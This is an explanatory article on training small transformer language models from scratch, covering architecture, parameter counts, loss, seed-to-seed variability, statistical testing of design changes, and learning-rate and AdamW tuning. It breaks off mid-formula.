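# Small transformer language models trained from scratch: how sensitive they are to design choices, and how far they can be understood

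## What a small language model is and how it is trained

A language model is a program that takes a stretch of text and assigns a probability to each piece of text that could come next. Almost all current language models are transformers, a kind of neural network that *Attention Is All You Need* (Vaswani, Shazeer and colleagues, 2017) introduced for machine translation. Training sets the numbers inside the network, called parameters or weights. The best-known models have many billions of parameters. A small model has from a few million to about 400 million, and one person with one graphics card can often train it in a day or two. That person chooses every setting and can inspect every weight, but may still be unable to explain why the model turned out as it did.

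### From text to probabilities

The usual reference design is GPT-2 small, the smallest model in a family OpenAI released in 2019. In *Writing an LLM from scratch, part 34b*, the programmer Giles Thomas rebuilt it one component at a time and trained each partial version on the same 92 million tokens, which gives a rough idea of what each component contributes.

A tokenizer first cuts the text into tokens. *Formal Algorithms for Transformers* (Phuong and Hutter, 2022) describes the options. Single characters make very long sequences, and whole words require a huge vocabulary that still fails on new words. Practical tokenizers therefore use common whole words and fragments such as "ing" and "pre". GPT-2's vocabulary has 50,257 tokens.

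The model then turns each token into a vector, which in GPT-2 small is a list of 768 numbers. It looks up one learned vector for the token and another for its position, and adds the two. Phuong and Hutter point out that without the position vector, a transformer would treat its input as an unordered bag of words.

This sum is the initial value of the residual stream, the vector at each position that the layers update. Each of GPT-2 small's 12 layers computes something from the stream and adds the result back in. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) describes the stream as a communication channel that does no processing itself: at any depth, it is the embedding plus the outputs of all earlier layers.

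Attention moves information from earlier positions to the current one. Each layer of GPT-2 small has 12 attention heads, and each head works in 64 dimensions with weight matrices of its own. From the vector xᵢ at position i, a head computes a query qᵢ = W_Q xᵢ, a key kᵢ = W_K xᵢ and a value vᵢ = W_V xᵢ. It then compares the query at position i with the keys at every position j up to and including i:

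Aᵢⱼ = exp(qᵢ·kⱼ / √d) / Σₘ exp(qᵢ·kₘ / √d), with m running from 1 to i

outputᵢ = W_O Σⱼ Aᵢⱼ vⱼ

Here d is 64. The first line is a softmax, a function that turns any list of scores into positive weights that add up to one. The second line uses those weights to take a weighted average of the values. Vaswani and colleagues write the core of this computation for all positions at once as softmax(QKᵀ/√d)V. Dividing by √d keeps the scores moderate. If the entries of q and k are independent with mean 0 and variance 1, their dot product has variance d, and large scores make the softmax gradients, which the model needs to learn, almost vanish.

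No position may use tokens that come after it, since those are what the model has to predict. The builder enforces this by setting the scores for later tokens to minus infinity. Thomas's first draft set them to zero, which does not work because exp(0) is 1, so the later tokens still get some weight.

Vaswani and colleagues join the outputs of the heads end to end and multiply the result by one large matrix. Elhage and colleagues show that this is the same as having each head add its own output to the stream separately. With the second description, a researcher can study or delete one head at a time.

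After attention comes the MLP, which treats each position on its own. It expands the 768 numbers to 3,072 neurons, applies a nonlinear function, and shrinks the result back to 768:

MLP(x) = W₂ f(W₁x + b₁) + b₂

In the 2017 transformer f set negative values to zero. GPT-2 uses a smoother curve called GELU.

Normalization keeps the numbers in a workable range. It subtracts the mean of a vector, divides by its standard deviation, then rescales and shifts each entry by learned amounts. GPT-2 normalizes the input to every attention part and every MLP, and the stream once more at the end. A final matrix, the unembedding, turns the last vector into 50,257 scores, and a softmax turns those into probabilities for the next token.

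Thomas's short runs gave these losses. The loss is the average negative log-probability of the correct next token, so lower is better. Uniform guessing would give a loss of 10.82.

| Components in place | Loss after 92 million tokens |
|---|---|
| Token embedding and unembedding only | 5.909 |
| Final normalization added | 5.734 |
| One attention head, its output replacing the stream | 5.934 |
| The same head, its output added to the stream | 5.553 |
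| Position embeddings added | 5.354 |
| 12 heads in place of one | 5.336 |
| MLP added | 5.295 |
| 12 layers, no normalization inside them | 10.75 |
| 12 layers, normalization inside them | 5.311 |

The model in the first row sees only the current token, so it can only learn which tokens tend to follow which. Attention made the model worse until its output was added to the residual stream, probably because one head otherwise had to preserve the current token and gather earlier ones at the same time. The twelve-layer model without internal normalization ended close to guessing, an example of training instability.

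Each row is a single run, and Thomas suspects that the gains from extra heads and from the MLP are within the noise. In the last row, twelve layers look no better than one after 92 million tokens, but they did better with longer training. When he trained both models on 3.26 billion tokens, the 12-layer model reached 3.399 and the one-layer model 4.165.

### Counting the parameters

The sizes above determine the exact number of parameters. Each layer has 7,085,568, with 2,360,064 in the attention part, 4,722,432 in the MLP and 3,072 in the two normalizations together.

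| Part | Calculation | Parameters |
|---|---|---|
| Token embedding | 50,257 × 768 | 38,597,376 |
| Position embedding | 1,024 × 768 | 786,432 |
| Layers | 12 × 7,085,568 | 85,026,816 |
| Final normalization | 2 × 768 | 1,536 |
| Total with a shared embedding matrix | | 124,412,160 |
| Separate unembedding | 768 × 50,257 | 38,597,376 |
| Total with separate matrices | | 163,009,536 |

Thomas (2026) counted the same two totals in his own code in *Writing an LLM from scratch, part 32g*. OpenAI's GPT-2 uses one matrix for both the token embedding and the output layer, transposed at the output. People therefore describe almost the same design as having 124 million parameters if it shares the matrix, or 163 million if it uses two.

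### Loss and perplexity

A model that predicts one token at a time also gives a probability to a whole text, the product of the probabilities of its tokens. Taking logarithms turns the product into a sum, and the loss is the average over N predictions:

L = −(1/N) Σₜ ln p(xₜ₊₁ | x₁, …, xₜ)

Loss computed with natural logarithms is measured in nats. Perplexity is e raised to the loss. A model with perplexity 40 is, on average, as uncertain as one that assigns equal probability to 40 tokens. Thomas's baseline model scored a loss of 3.692 on his test set, a perplexity of about 40. OpenAI's GPT-2 small weights scored 3.500 on the same text, a perplexity of about 33. The gap of 0.192 nats means that the geometric average of the probability given to the correct token was about 21 per cent higher with OpenAI's weights.

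Loss and perplexity are comparable only between models tested on the same text with the same tokenizer. In *mini-LLM*, the developer vous99 trained a 30-million-parameter model on simple children's stories overnight on a laptop and reports a loss of 1.15 (a perplexity of 3.17). This does not make the model ten times better than GPT-2, because its vocabulary is smaller, at 8,192 entries, so even uniform guessing gives a lower loss (9.01), and children's stories are far easier to predict than web pages.

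### One training step

Before training, the weights are random and the loss is near the uniform baseline. Training then repeats the same step many times. Thomas's long runs took 33,165 steps, each on a batch of 96 sequences of 1,024 tokens.

The model first computes next-token probabilities at every position in the batch. The targets are the same sequences shifted by one: for the input "The fat cat sat on the" the targets are "fat cat sat on the mat", so a single sequence supplies over a thousand predictions. The program averages their losses. It then works backwards through the network to find the gradient, which states for every weight how fast the loss would change if that weight moved slightly. Last, the optimizer changes all the weights at once. In the plainest version,

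θ ← θ − η g

where θ stands for the weights, g for the gradient and η for the learning rate, a number that sets the size of the step. Most builders use Adam, an optimizer that keeps running averages of each weight's gradient and of its square, and divides the first by the square root of the second, so that weights with large and small gradients move by comparable amounts. The learning rate usually changes along the way. Thomas raised it in a straight line over the first 5 per cent of training and lowered it along a cosine curve after that.

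Hyperparameters are the settings that the builder fixes before training. Thomas (2025), in *Writing an LLM from scratch, part 28*, lists the architectural ones: vocabulary, context length, width, number of heads and layers, whether the query, key and value matrices get bias terms, and the rate of dropout (the random zeroing of some activations during training). He also had to choose the data and how much of it to use, and settled on 20 tokens per parameter, a rule of thumb drawn from DeepMind's work on how to divide a computing budget between model size and data. He had to decide how to cut up the documents too, because trimming each one to 1,024 tokens would have thrown away 29 per cent of the text.

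Some design choices are software defaults, which are easy to miss. Thomas used PyTorch, which initializes embedding weights with a standard deviation of 1 but initializes the weights of an output matrix with 768 inputs to within about 0.036 of zero. When he used one matrix for both, the initial loss was about 460 because the model assigned almost all its probability to wrong tokens.

The initial weights, the order of the data, and the activations that dropout removes are chosen at random. A number called the random seed determines these choices, and results differ somewhat from seed to seed even when every other setting is the same. Changing the design can also change the random choices. Thomas notes that the extra output matrix in his 12-head version used up random numbers, so comparing it with the one-head version partly meant comparing two different starting points.

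### The models researchers use

The smallest models are trained on algorithmic tasks, such as addition that wraps around at a fixed number. The correct rule is known in advance, so researchers have something definite to look for in the weights. *Algorithmic Capabilities of Random Transformers* (2024) uses such tasks to study transformers whose middle layers are frozen at their random starting values, so that only the embedding and unembedding are trained. Elhage and colleagues simplified the architecture rather than the task. They studied language models with at most two layers and no MLPs, because they had had much less success with MLPs.

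A second group of models is trained on simple stories. For *TinyStories*, Eldan and Li (2023) had GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 write short stories using the vocabulary of a three- or four-year-old, and required each story to include three randomly chosen words so that the stories would vary. Models with under 10 million parameters, usually trained in less than a day on one graphics card, then wrote fluent stories several paragraphs long, which models of about 125 million parameters trained on general text rarely manage. Fluency appeared in smaller models than reasoning did. Given a story in which Lily likes cats and dogs and her mother refuses her a dog, a 2.5-million-parameter model had Lily ask her mother for a dog again, while a 33-million-parameter model had her ask her father for a cat. After inspecting examples, Eldan and Li also judged the heads and neurons of these models easier to interpret.

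Reproductions of GPT-2 small are the next step up. Thomas's first reproduction took about 48 hours on a consumer graphics card. *Reproducing GPT-2 (124M) in llm.c in 90 minutes for $20* (Willison, May 2024) describes Andrej Karpathy's program for doing it faster on eight rented data-centre cards.

In *Pythia*, Biderman, Schoelkopf and colleagues (2023) trained models from 70 million to 12 billion parameters on the same data in the same order. They published 154 checkpoints (saved copies of the weights) for each model, along with a tool that reconstructs the exact contents of every training batch. In *PolyPythias*, van der Wal, Lesci and colleagues (2025) extended the suite to ten random seeds at each of five sizes, from 14 to 410 million parameters. A small model's total parameter count can be misleading, because many of the parameters may be in the embeddings. The 70-million-parameter model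 has only 18.9 million outside them, and Biderman and colleagues recommend using that smaller count as the measure of size.

The obvious attraction of all these models is that they are cheap enough to train repeatedly. Researchers can afford fifty full runs at these sizes, whereas van der Wal and colleagues stopped at 410 million parameters because they lacked the computing power to go larger. Researchers also have the data, checkpoints and weights, which the makers of commercial systems seldom release together.

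The evidence is mixed on whether findings from small models carry over to large ones. Eldan and Li saw familiar trade-offs between width and depth in their tiny models. But Biderman and colleagues found that accuracy on some tasks began to correlate with how often the relevant terms appeared in the training data only after 65,000 steps, and only in models with at least 2.8 billion parameters. Small models also have their own problems. In the PolyPythias runs, accuracy on some tasks fell partway through training at every size except 410 million parameters.

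### Reproducing, predicting and explaining

Reproducing a run means getting the same model again, or at least one that scores the same, but a matching loss is weak evidence of having the same model. Thomas's second implementation, in a different software library, reached a test loss of 3.419, compared with 3.538 for his earlier one with the same training hyperparameters. He guesses that the improvement came from lucky initial weights and higher numerical precision. The new model also beat OpenAI's 3.500, yet OpenAI's weights still did better after he trained both to follow instructions. ChatGPT later flagged a bug in the code for that evaluation while checking a draft post, but fixing it changed the order of Thomas's own models and left OpenAI's ahead (Thomas, 2026, *How I use AI on this blog*).

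A different aim is to predict whether a change, such as removing dropout or doubling the learning rate, will lower the loss. This requires comparing training runs and finding differences larger than a different random seed would produce. It can be done without knowing what happens inside the network.

Explaining a model's trained weights means stating what procedure they carry out. Copying the weight file reproduces the model perfectly but doesn't explain it. OpenAI's *Understanding neural networks through sparse circuits* (2025) describes an example in a model trained with most of its weights at zero. A handful of connections record which quotation mark opened a string in Python code and produce the matching one at the end. These connections are enough to do the task on their own, and the model fails at it when they are removed. With such an explanation, one can predict what happens when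 a given part is deleted, but not whether the same connections would have formed under another seed or learning rate.

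## How far training runs differ when only the random seed changes

Suppose a builder removes dropout and the test loss falls by 0.05. Dropout may have been harming the model, or the second run may have had a luckier random seed. To tell which, the builder has to know how much the loss varies when only the seed changes.

### Where the randomness comes from

Setting the seed just before building the model gives the same initial weights only if the design stays the same. Adding a bias term can change these weights, as the extra output matrix did in Thomas's 12-head model.

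Data order is random if the program shuffles the training text. The software used to train the Pythia models shuffles whole documents and then packs them into fixed-length sequences, so a new seed changes where the documents are cut, and therefore the contents of the sequences as well as their order. Reading the batches in a fixed order removes this source of randomness.

At every step, dropout randomly chooses which activations to zero. An experimenter can vary these choices while keeping the initial weights the same, or the reverse, by setting the seed a second time after building the model.

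Two runs with the same seeds can still differ because computers round their sums, so (a + b) + c may not match a + (b + c) in the last digit. A graphics card adds thousands of numbers in parallel, in an order that depends on the type of card, the software routine and how the program splits up the batch. The resulting differences are tiny at first, but they can grow because each training step builds on the one before. Some software can be set to use only routines that give the same result each time on the same machine.

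### Equal scores, different answers

In the fifty PolyPythias runs, van der Wal and colleagues kept the hyperparameters, code and dataset the same at each model size. Each seed changed both the initial weights and the packing of the data, so the runs show only the combined effect of the two.

They tested the models on multiple-choice questions, many of them about school science. At any given size, accuracy was much the same for nearly every seed. They also compared the runs question by question using Cohen's kappa, a measure of how often two respondents agree beyond what chance would produce:

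κ = (pₒ − pₑ) / (1 − pₑ)

Here pₒ is the share of questions on which two models give the same answer, and pₑ is the share on which they would agree by chance. A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means chance level. The runs ended with a kappa of only about 0.5 against the seed-0 run of the same size. With four equally popular options, chance agreement is 25 per cent, so a kappa of 0.5 means two models pick the same option 62.5 per cent of the time.

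Agreement between runs peaked at about 0.7 around step 1,000, fell to 0.5 by about step 10,000 and stayed there until training ended at step 143,000. In the later part of training, each model agreed more and more with its own final answers, which means the runs were settling on different answers.

Two of the fifty runs, seeds 3 and 4 at 410 million parameters, had final accuracy more than two standard deviations from the average for their size. They were also the only runs with loss spikes, which are sudden jumps in the loss during training. Van der Wal and colleagues call their outlier rule a simple heuristic, but the match with the spikes makes it more convincing. Someone who trained only three of the ten 410-million-parameter runs would have had a 47 per cent chance of missing both outliers.

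Some of the spread between seeds may come from the tests. Scores on gender-bias benchmarks varied a lot from seed to seed, and van der Wal and colleagues suspect the benchmarks are unreliable because they are small or have poor questions.

Multiple-choice answers are also a coarse measure, since a model's probabilities can shift a good deal without changing its top choice. Fehlauer, Mahowald and Pimentel (2025), in *Convergence and Divergence of Language Models under Different Random Seeds*, compared the full next-token probabilities of the same models. For a context c and two models θ and θ′ that differ only in their seed, they computed the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence:

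KL(θ, θ′; c) = Σₛ p_θ(s | c) ln [ p_θ(s | c) / p_θ′(s | c) ]

The sum runs over every token s in the vocabulary. The result is zero if the two models give identical probabilities, and it grows as they move apart. Averaging over pairs of seeds and over contexts, and reversing the sign so that higher means more alike, gives what they call expected convergence:

E[conv] = −E[ KL(θ, θ′; c) ]

They chose this over a correlation between the models' scores because a correlation can be low even when the models' predictions are almost identical. For example, two untrained models both give nearly uniform probabilities, but their small random deviations from uniform don't correlate.

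Using five seeds per size and 4,662 tokens of held-out text, they found four phases.

| Training steps | Similarity between seeds | What the models have learned |
|---|---|---|
| 0 to 16 | Hardly changes | Almost nothing; predictions are near uniform |
| 16 to 256 | Rises sharply | How common each token is, regardless of context |
| 256 to 2,000 | Falls sharply | First uses of context |
| From 2,000 | Rises slowly in the larger models | Better use of context |

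The last phase begins as the models get better at using long contexts. Fehlauer and colleagues link this to the formation of induction heads, attention heads that find an earlier occurrence of the current token and predict the token that followed it. Runs with different seeds became similar again faster in larger models. In the smallest models, similarity mostly levelled off, and two runs ended training about as different as two untrained models.

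By the end of training, models with different seeds agreed well on frequent tokens and on function words such as "the", but less well on nouns, verbs and adjectives. On rare tokens, they disagreed more than they had before training.

The exact step numbers may not apply to other models, because the learning rate was still rising during the early phases. The five seeds include seed 3, one of the two outliers at 410 million parameters, so the results may overstate how much ordinary runs of that size differ.

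The loss kept falling even while models trained with different seeds were growing less alike in their predictions. This can happen because untrained models all make the same poor guess, and there are many ways to improve on it. The average loss hides the resulting differences because a model that does worse on one token can make up for it on another. For example, if model A gives the correct token a probability of 0.5 in one context and 0.25 in another, and model B does the reverse, both have an average loss of 1.04 even though their predictions differ in both contexts.

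Average accuracy can also be stable across runs when the answers to individual questions differ. If two models each have an independent 60 per cent chance of getting any question right, exactly one of them will be right on about 48 per cent of questions. But over 1,000 questions, the standard deviation of each model's accuracy is only about 1.5 percentage points. Stable averages are therefore weak evidence that two runs have learned the same things. Similarly, Thomas found that of two models with losses close to GPT-2 small's, one did about as well as GPT-2 small after instruction training and the other did much worse.

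### Thomas's single-run comparisons

Few people can afford fifty runs, and Thomas had roughly one per idea when he tried to close the gap between his 163-million-parameter model and GPT-2 small. He rented machines with eight A100 graphics cards, trained a baseline, and then changed one thing at a time. The baseline took almost three and a half hours, and each run cost around $50. *Writing an LLM from scratch, part 32j* (Thomas, 2026) gives these test losses, including one he corrected after a mistake.

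| Change from the baseline | Test loss | Improvement |
|---|---|---|
| One shared matrix for embedding and output | 3.874 | −0.183 |
| Weight decay at a value he derived from a Cerebras paper | 3.814 | −0.122 |
| None (baseline) | 3.692 | |
| Full 32-bit arithmetic | 3.679 | 0.013 |
| Gradient clipping | 3.678 | 0.013 |
| Bias terms for queries, keys and values | 3.669 | 0.022 |
| Weight decay cut from 0.1 to 0.01 | 3.643 | 0.049 |
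| Dropout removed | 3.641 | 0.050 |
| Learning rate raised from 0.0004 to 0.0014, and scheduled | 3.602 | 0.090 |

Weight decay pulls the weights slightly towards zero at each step, and gradient clipping caps the size of the gradient.

Six of the eight changes seem to have helped. To find out how much of this was luck, Thomas first retrained the baseline with nothing changed in *Writing an LLM from scratch, part 32i*. The two baseline runs were more than a month apart and on different machines of the same type. Their final weights were identical to the last bit, so on that type of machine the seed fully determined the result.

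In *Writing an LLM from scratch, part 32k*, Thomas (2026) next changed the seed in three ways. His published training loop reads its batches in a fixed order, so only the initial weights and dropout could vary. The standard deviations below are recalculated from his losses.

| What varied | Three test losses | Mean | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Initial weights and dropout | 3.6915, 3.6735, 3.6536 | 3.6729 | 0.0190 |
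| Dropout only | 3.6915, 3.6814, 3.6805 | 3.6845 | 0.0061 |
| Initial weights only | 3.6814, 3.6739, 3.6643 | 3.6732 | 0.0085 |

The formula for estimating a standard deviation from a sample is

s = √[ Σᵢ (xᵢ − x̄)² / (n − 1) ]

Dividing by n makes the result too small, because the sample mean x̄ is always closer to the sample than the true mean is. Thomas divided by n in the first test and got 0.0155, whereas dividing by n − 1 gives 0.0190. He mentions this correction in a footnote. In the other two tests he seems not to have divided at all, so his figures of 0.0087 and 0.0121 are too large.

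Gradient clipping lowered the loss by 0.013 (0.014 in his earlier table, which used rounded losses). If the loss of a single run has a standard deviation of 0.019, the difference between two independent runs has a standard deviation of √2 × 0.019, or 0.027, so this gain could easily be due to chance. Changing the baseline's seed from 42 to 67 lowered the loss by 0.038, more than clipping, bias terms or 32-bit arithmetic did. The estimate of 0.019 is rough because it comes from only three runs. If the losses follow a normal distribution, its 95 per cent confidence interval runs from 0.010 to 0.12.

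### Do the initial weights matter most?

Thomas concluded that most of the random variation comes from the initial weights. The obvious check is to compare the variances of the last two tests. Varying the weights gave a variance 1.9 times as large as varying dropout did. If the two sources really had equal effects, the ratio of two variances from three runs each would follow an F distribution with 2 and 2 degrees of freedom, for which

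P(ratio ≥ f) = 1 / (1 + f)

A ratio of 1.9 or more would then occur 34 per cent of the time, but significance at the 5 per cent level requires a ratio of at least 19. The two tests also share a run, which the F distribution doesn't allow for. These variances therefore don't support Thomas's conclusion.

The initial weights may still affect the score. All seven models together give a better test of this, because some of them started from the same weights. The three that started from the seed-42 weights scored between 3.681 and 3.692, and the two that started from the seed-67 weights scored 3.654 and 3.664. The ratio of the variance between groups to the variance within them is 5.9, below the 9.3 needed for significance at the 5 per cent level. This suggests an effect, but a few more runs would be needed to settle the question. Because all the runs used the same data order, they can't show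 how the effect of the initial weights compares with that of data order.

If starting points do matter, builders can take advantage of it by giving two designs the same initial weights. The variance of the difference between designs A and B is

Var(A − B) = σ_A² + σ_B² − 2ρσ_Aσ_B

where ρ is the correlation between their results across seeds. If a set of weights is unlucky for both designs, ρ is positive and some of the bad luck cancels out.

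Most of Thomas's comparisons benefit from the smaller spread between runs with the same initial weights, because his modified models usually started from the baseline's weights. With only three runs to estimate the spread, a new run has to lie about five standard deviations from their mean to be significant at the 5 per cent level. For runs with the same initial weights, that means a difference of 0.030. Removing dropout, cutting weight decay and changing the learning rate all exceed this threshold, with losses 0.042 to 0.083 below the mean of the same-weights runs. Gradient clipping and 32-bit arithmetic do not reach it. With the full spread of 0.019, the threshold would be 0.094, and none of the six improvements would be significant. So Thomas was probably right about which changes helped, but he could tell only because the runs started from the same weights.

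This reasoning assumes that the modified designs vary as much as the baseline does. It also can't support the result for the bias terms, which changed the initial weights. A change that helps with one set of initial weights could help less with another.

### Putting the changes together

Thomas then combined the five changes that looked useful and practical, leaving out 32-bit arithmetic because it more than doubled the training time. The five separate gains add up to 0.224.

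| Combination | Sum of separate gains | Actual gain |
|---|---|---|
| All five changes | 0.224 | 0.087 |
| Without bias terms | 0.202 | 0.114 |
| Without bias terms or the weight decay change | 0.153 | 0.101 |

Some of the shortfall probably reflects real overlap, since two changes may fix the same problem. Part may also come from the baseline, which had the highest loss of the seven models in the seed tests. Each separate gain includes whatever bad luck the baseline had, so adding up four gains counts that bad luck four times.

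Bias terms lowered the loss by 0.022 on their own but raised it by 0.027 when combined with other changes. Thomas wondered whether they stabilize training in a way that conflicts with the learning rate schedule. Noise would explain the reversal just as well, because both numbers are within one standard deviation of the difference between two runs. He later wrote that the original gain might have been noise. Similarly, the weight decay change lowered the loss by 0.049 on its own but by only 0.013 in combination. Separating real interactions from noise would have required 26 more runs at $50 each to test every combination of the five changes, even with one run per combination.

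He also trained two of these models at home on an RTX 3090, a consumer graphics card. The card could hold only six sequences at a time, so his program added up the gradients from sixteen batches before each update to match the batch of 96 he had used on the rented machines. The baseline came out at 3.684, only 0.008 better than the rented version, and the best combination at 3.538, 0.040 better.

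That second gap is bigger than the effects of several changes he was testing. Thomas compared the initial weights on the two machines and found them identical, and this combination had no dropout. The gap probably comes from rounding and the different routines the two types of card use, although the code for adding up gradients was also new. The combination's higher learning rate may also have made it more sensitive to small disturbances. If so, the spread he measured on the baseline is too small for judging the combination.

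### Gains under one seed, losses under the next

Thomas's changes were mostly standard ones. New training methods are riskier, because the first report of a gain may rest on a single lucky run. One example is pre-pretraining, which means training a model briefly on an artificial language, such as sequences of matching brackets, before training it on real text. An earlier experiment on a model with 1 billion parameters found that this reduced the number of training tokens needed by 33 per cent, but the experiment used only one run.

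In *Instability of LLM Pre-Pretraining*, Riazhskykh, Luu and Bojar (2026) tested the same idea with three seeds per set-up. Their smallest models had 154 million parameters outside the embeddings and were trained for 500 steps on brackets, then 10,000 steps on text. The 48 set-ups covered every combination of six natural languages, four bracket languages and two tokenizers. They measured the percentage of tokens that pre-pretraining saved in reaching the final loss of a model trained only on real text. The percentage was negative if the pre-pretrained model did worse.

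Of the 48 set-ups, 20 gained under all three seeds, 6 lost under all three, and 22 gave mixed results. In one Albanian set-up, the savings were 12, −18 and 13 per cent. If pre-pretraining did nothing and each run were equally likely to gain or lose, we would expect about 6 consistent gains, 6 consistent losses and 36 mixed results, so it does seem to have some benefit. The benefit was clearest in English, where seven of the eight set-ups gained under all three seeds. But at a larger size, with 481 million parameters outside the embeddings, one English set-up gave savings of 17, −22 and −21 per cent.

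The coin-toss comparison has a weakness because set-ups with the same language and seed probably share a text-only model. If that model did unusually well by chance, several set-ups would look bad at once. This may have happened in Albanian, where three of the four bracket languages lost between 18 and 23 per cent under the same seed and tokenizer.

The measure also magnifies noise. Late in training the loss curve is nearly flat, so a small difference in loss corresponds to a large difference in tokens. If the loss were falling by 0.01 per 1,000 steps, a seed difference of 0.019 would shift the result by 1,900 steps, or 19 per cent of the run.

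Yamaguchi, Inaba and colleagues (2026) report results more favourable to the method in *Synthetic Pre-Pretraining Survives Scale, but Not as a Grammatical Prior*. They used batches of 2.1 million tokens, about 32 times as large as those of Riazhskykh and colleagues. They suspected that small batches, which make the gradients noisier, had caused earlier work to mistake the effects of lucky starting points for gains from the method. They tested twelve combinations of model size and training data, with models from 500 million to 3 billion parameters. In nine of these, the method raised average accuracy on general tests by at least 0.6 percentage points.

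They had the resources to run three seeds for only one of these combinations, with 3 billion parameters. Its gains on HellaSwag, a test of choosing a sensible ending to a passage, were 3.6, 3.4 and 2.7 points. The HellaSwag scores of the models without pre-pretraining differed from each other by at most 0.7 points, so three seeds are plenty to establish the gain. On BLiMP, which tests whether a model prefers grammatical sentences to ungrammatical ones, the changes were −0.3, 0.1 and 0.9 points, too inconsistent to establish from three seeds whether there is any effect.

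BLiMP scores also fluctuated within a single run. In half of the twelve combinations, switching from the last checkpoint to the average of the last six changed whether pre-pretraining appeared to help. One apparent gain of 2.9 points became a loss of 0.3. Averaging checkpoints smooths out these fluctuations with little extra compute, but it doesn't replace extra seeds, because all the checkpoints of a run come from the same initial weights and data order.

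### What a sound comparison needs

The number of runs depends on how the effect compares with the noise. For an 80 per cent chance of detecting a true difference δ at the 5 per cent level, each design needs roughly

n ≈ 15.7 σ² / δ²

runs, where σ is the standard deviation between seeds. With σ = 0.019, a gain of 0.05 needs about four runs per design, after allowing for the small sample. Gradient clipping's gain of 0.013 would need about 33 per design, or more than $3,000 at Thomas's prices. That is a lot to spend on a setting that costs almost nothing to switch on.

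Giving both designs the same starting weights can considerably reduce the number of training runs needed. The builder trains both designs with each of several seeds, takes the difference for each seed, and tests whether the average difference is zero. If Thomas's same-weights figure of 0.0061 is right, and clipping helps equally from every starting point, about six pairs would be enough.

Small models also make it possible to test several changes at once. In *Three-Phase Transformer*, Abu Ayyash (2026) trained a 5.5-million-parameter model with all 64 on/off combinations of six features, which took just over three hours. Each feature's effect is estimated as the average of the 32 runs with it minus the average of the 32 without it. If the noise is independent across runs, this estimate has a quarter of the standard deviation of a single run. One feature lowered perplexity by 0.74 on average,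 while another changed it by 0.005. But these runs lasted only 2,000 steps, and more of them would not have shown that one feature, which raised perplexity by 1.9 at that length, lowered it slightly at 20,000 steps.

Abu Ayyash compared two versions of his design at 123 million parameters, using three seeds for each, and found no clear difference between them. They may still differ, because a comparison with so few seeds can easily miss a small difference.

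The builder should choose the seeds before seeing any results. Thomas noticed that seed 67 gave better models than seed 42 and started two of his combined runs with it, but then decided this was unfair because he had tested all the separate changes with seed 42. Picking the best of many ideas causes a similar problem. If someone tests eight useless changes once each, and runs vary with a standard deviation of 0.019, the best of them will on average look 0.027 better than a typical run. The builder should therefore confirm the best change with new runs.

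The seeds should vary everything the conclusion is meant to cover. If a builder wants to know whether a change will help on newly shuffled data, the data order has to vary too, which it never did in Thomas's tests. Both designs need repeated runs, because one may be less stable than the other. The result of every run should be published along with the average, since an average alone would have hidden the two spiking runs at 410 million parameters.

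## Learning rate, optimizer and weight decay

If two designs need different learning rates but the builder trains both at the same rate, the design better suited to that rate will look better. Averaging over more seeds doesn't remove this bias. Finding a good rate for each design takes work, because the best rate depends on the optimizer, the weight decay, the normalization and the size of the model.

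### The AdamW update

AdamW, the usual optimizer for language models, is Adam with weight decay built into the step. For each weight θ, Adam's running averages of the gradient g and of its square are:

mₜ = β₁ mₜ₋₁ + (1 − β₁) gₜ

vₜ = β₂ vₜ₋₁ + (1 − β₂) gₜ²

It then changes the weight:

θₜ₊₁ = θₜ − ηₜ mₜ / (√vₜ + ε) − ηₜ λ θₜ

Here ηₜ is the learning rate at step t, λ is the weight decay coefficient, and ε is a tiny number that prevents division by zero. *Small-Scale Proxies for Large-Scale Transformer Training Instabilities* (Wortsman, Liu and colleagues, 2024) used β₁ = 0.9, β₂ = 0.95 and ε = 10⁻⁸. The two averages start at zero, so most programs scale them up during the first steps.

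If a weight's gradient stays the same from step to step, m/√v is close to 1 or −1 and the weight moves by about η. If the gradient keeps changing sign, m stays small and the weight moves less. The learning rate therefore almost directly sets how far a weight moves, except where the gradient is so small that ε makes up most of the denominator. Wortsman and colleagues found that gradients shrink as models grow and as the learning rate rises, and that the usual ε then makes the steps too small.

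Warm-up raises the learning rate gradually at the start of training. At the first step, m equals g and √v equals the absolute value of g (after bias correction), so every weight moves by the full η, however noisy its gradient is. A low rate keeps these steps small until the averages cover enough batches. Wortsman and colleagues found that longer warm-up lowered the loss, especially in the larger models, which could not train at a peak rate of 0.3 without it.

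After warm-up, most schedules lower the learning rate again. A high rate keeps the weights jumping around a good solution, and lowering it lets them settle. Losses measured before the rate falls are a poor guide to the final result, because a run with a higher loss at that point can overtake one with a lower loss as the rate falls.

Quadrupling the number of independent sequences per batch halves the noise in g, but the same training text then provides only a quarter as many steps. Wen, Hall and colleagues (2026) tuned a 130-million-parameter model in *Fantastic Pretraining Optimizers and Where to Find Them* and found that halving the batch from 256 to 128 sequences lowered the loss from 3.282 to 3.263.

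Weight decay multiplies each weight by 1 − ηλ at every step. With η = 0.001 and λ = 0.1, a weight that received no gradient would shrink to 37 per cent of its size in 10,000 steps. In PyTorch's version of AdamW, which follows the formula above, raising the learning rate also strengthens the decay. The inventors of AdamW recommended keeping the two separate:

θₜ₊₁ = θₜ − sₜ (η mₜ / (√vₜ + ε) + λ θₜ)

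where η is now the peak learning rate and sₜ, between 0 and 1, is the schedule. Wortsman and colleagues found that this version made the final loss less sensitive to the choice of learning rate.

### The curve of loss against learning rate

To find a good learning rate, developers train the same model at several rates and plot the final loss against the rate. The curve is usually U-shaped. At low rates, the loss is high because the weights don't move far enough in the available steps.

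At high learning rates, the steps overshoot the minimum. For a single weight θ with loss ½hθ², where h is the curvature, plain gradient descent with learning rate η gives θ ← (1 − ηh)θ. If ηh is between 1 and 2, each step jumps past the minimum but lands closer to it. If ηh is greater than 2, each step lands farther away and the loss grows without bound.

In a real network the curvature changes during training. *Measuring the Local Shape of Learning-Rate Transfer Curves* (Ishikawa, Yokota and Karakida, 2026) discusses the common finding that under plain gradient descent the largest curvature often settles near 2/η, so a higher learning rate η goes with a flatter region of the loss. It also reports that the slope of the U-shaped curve of loss against learning rate shrank roughly as η^(−3/2) in several kinds of network, including GPT-style models. If that rule held exactly on the left-hand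 side of the curve, quadrupling a rate that is far too low would halve the gap between its loss and the lowest loss on the curve.

Wortsman and colleagues summarize the whole curve in one number, the learning-rate sensitivity:

S = average over η of [ min(L(η), L₀) − L* ]

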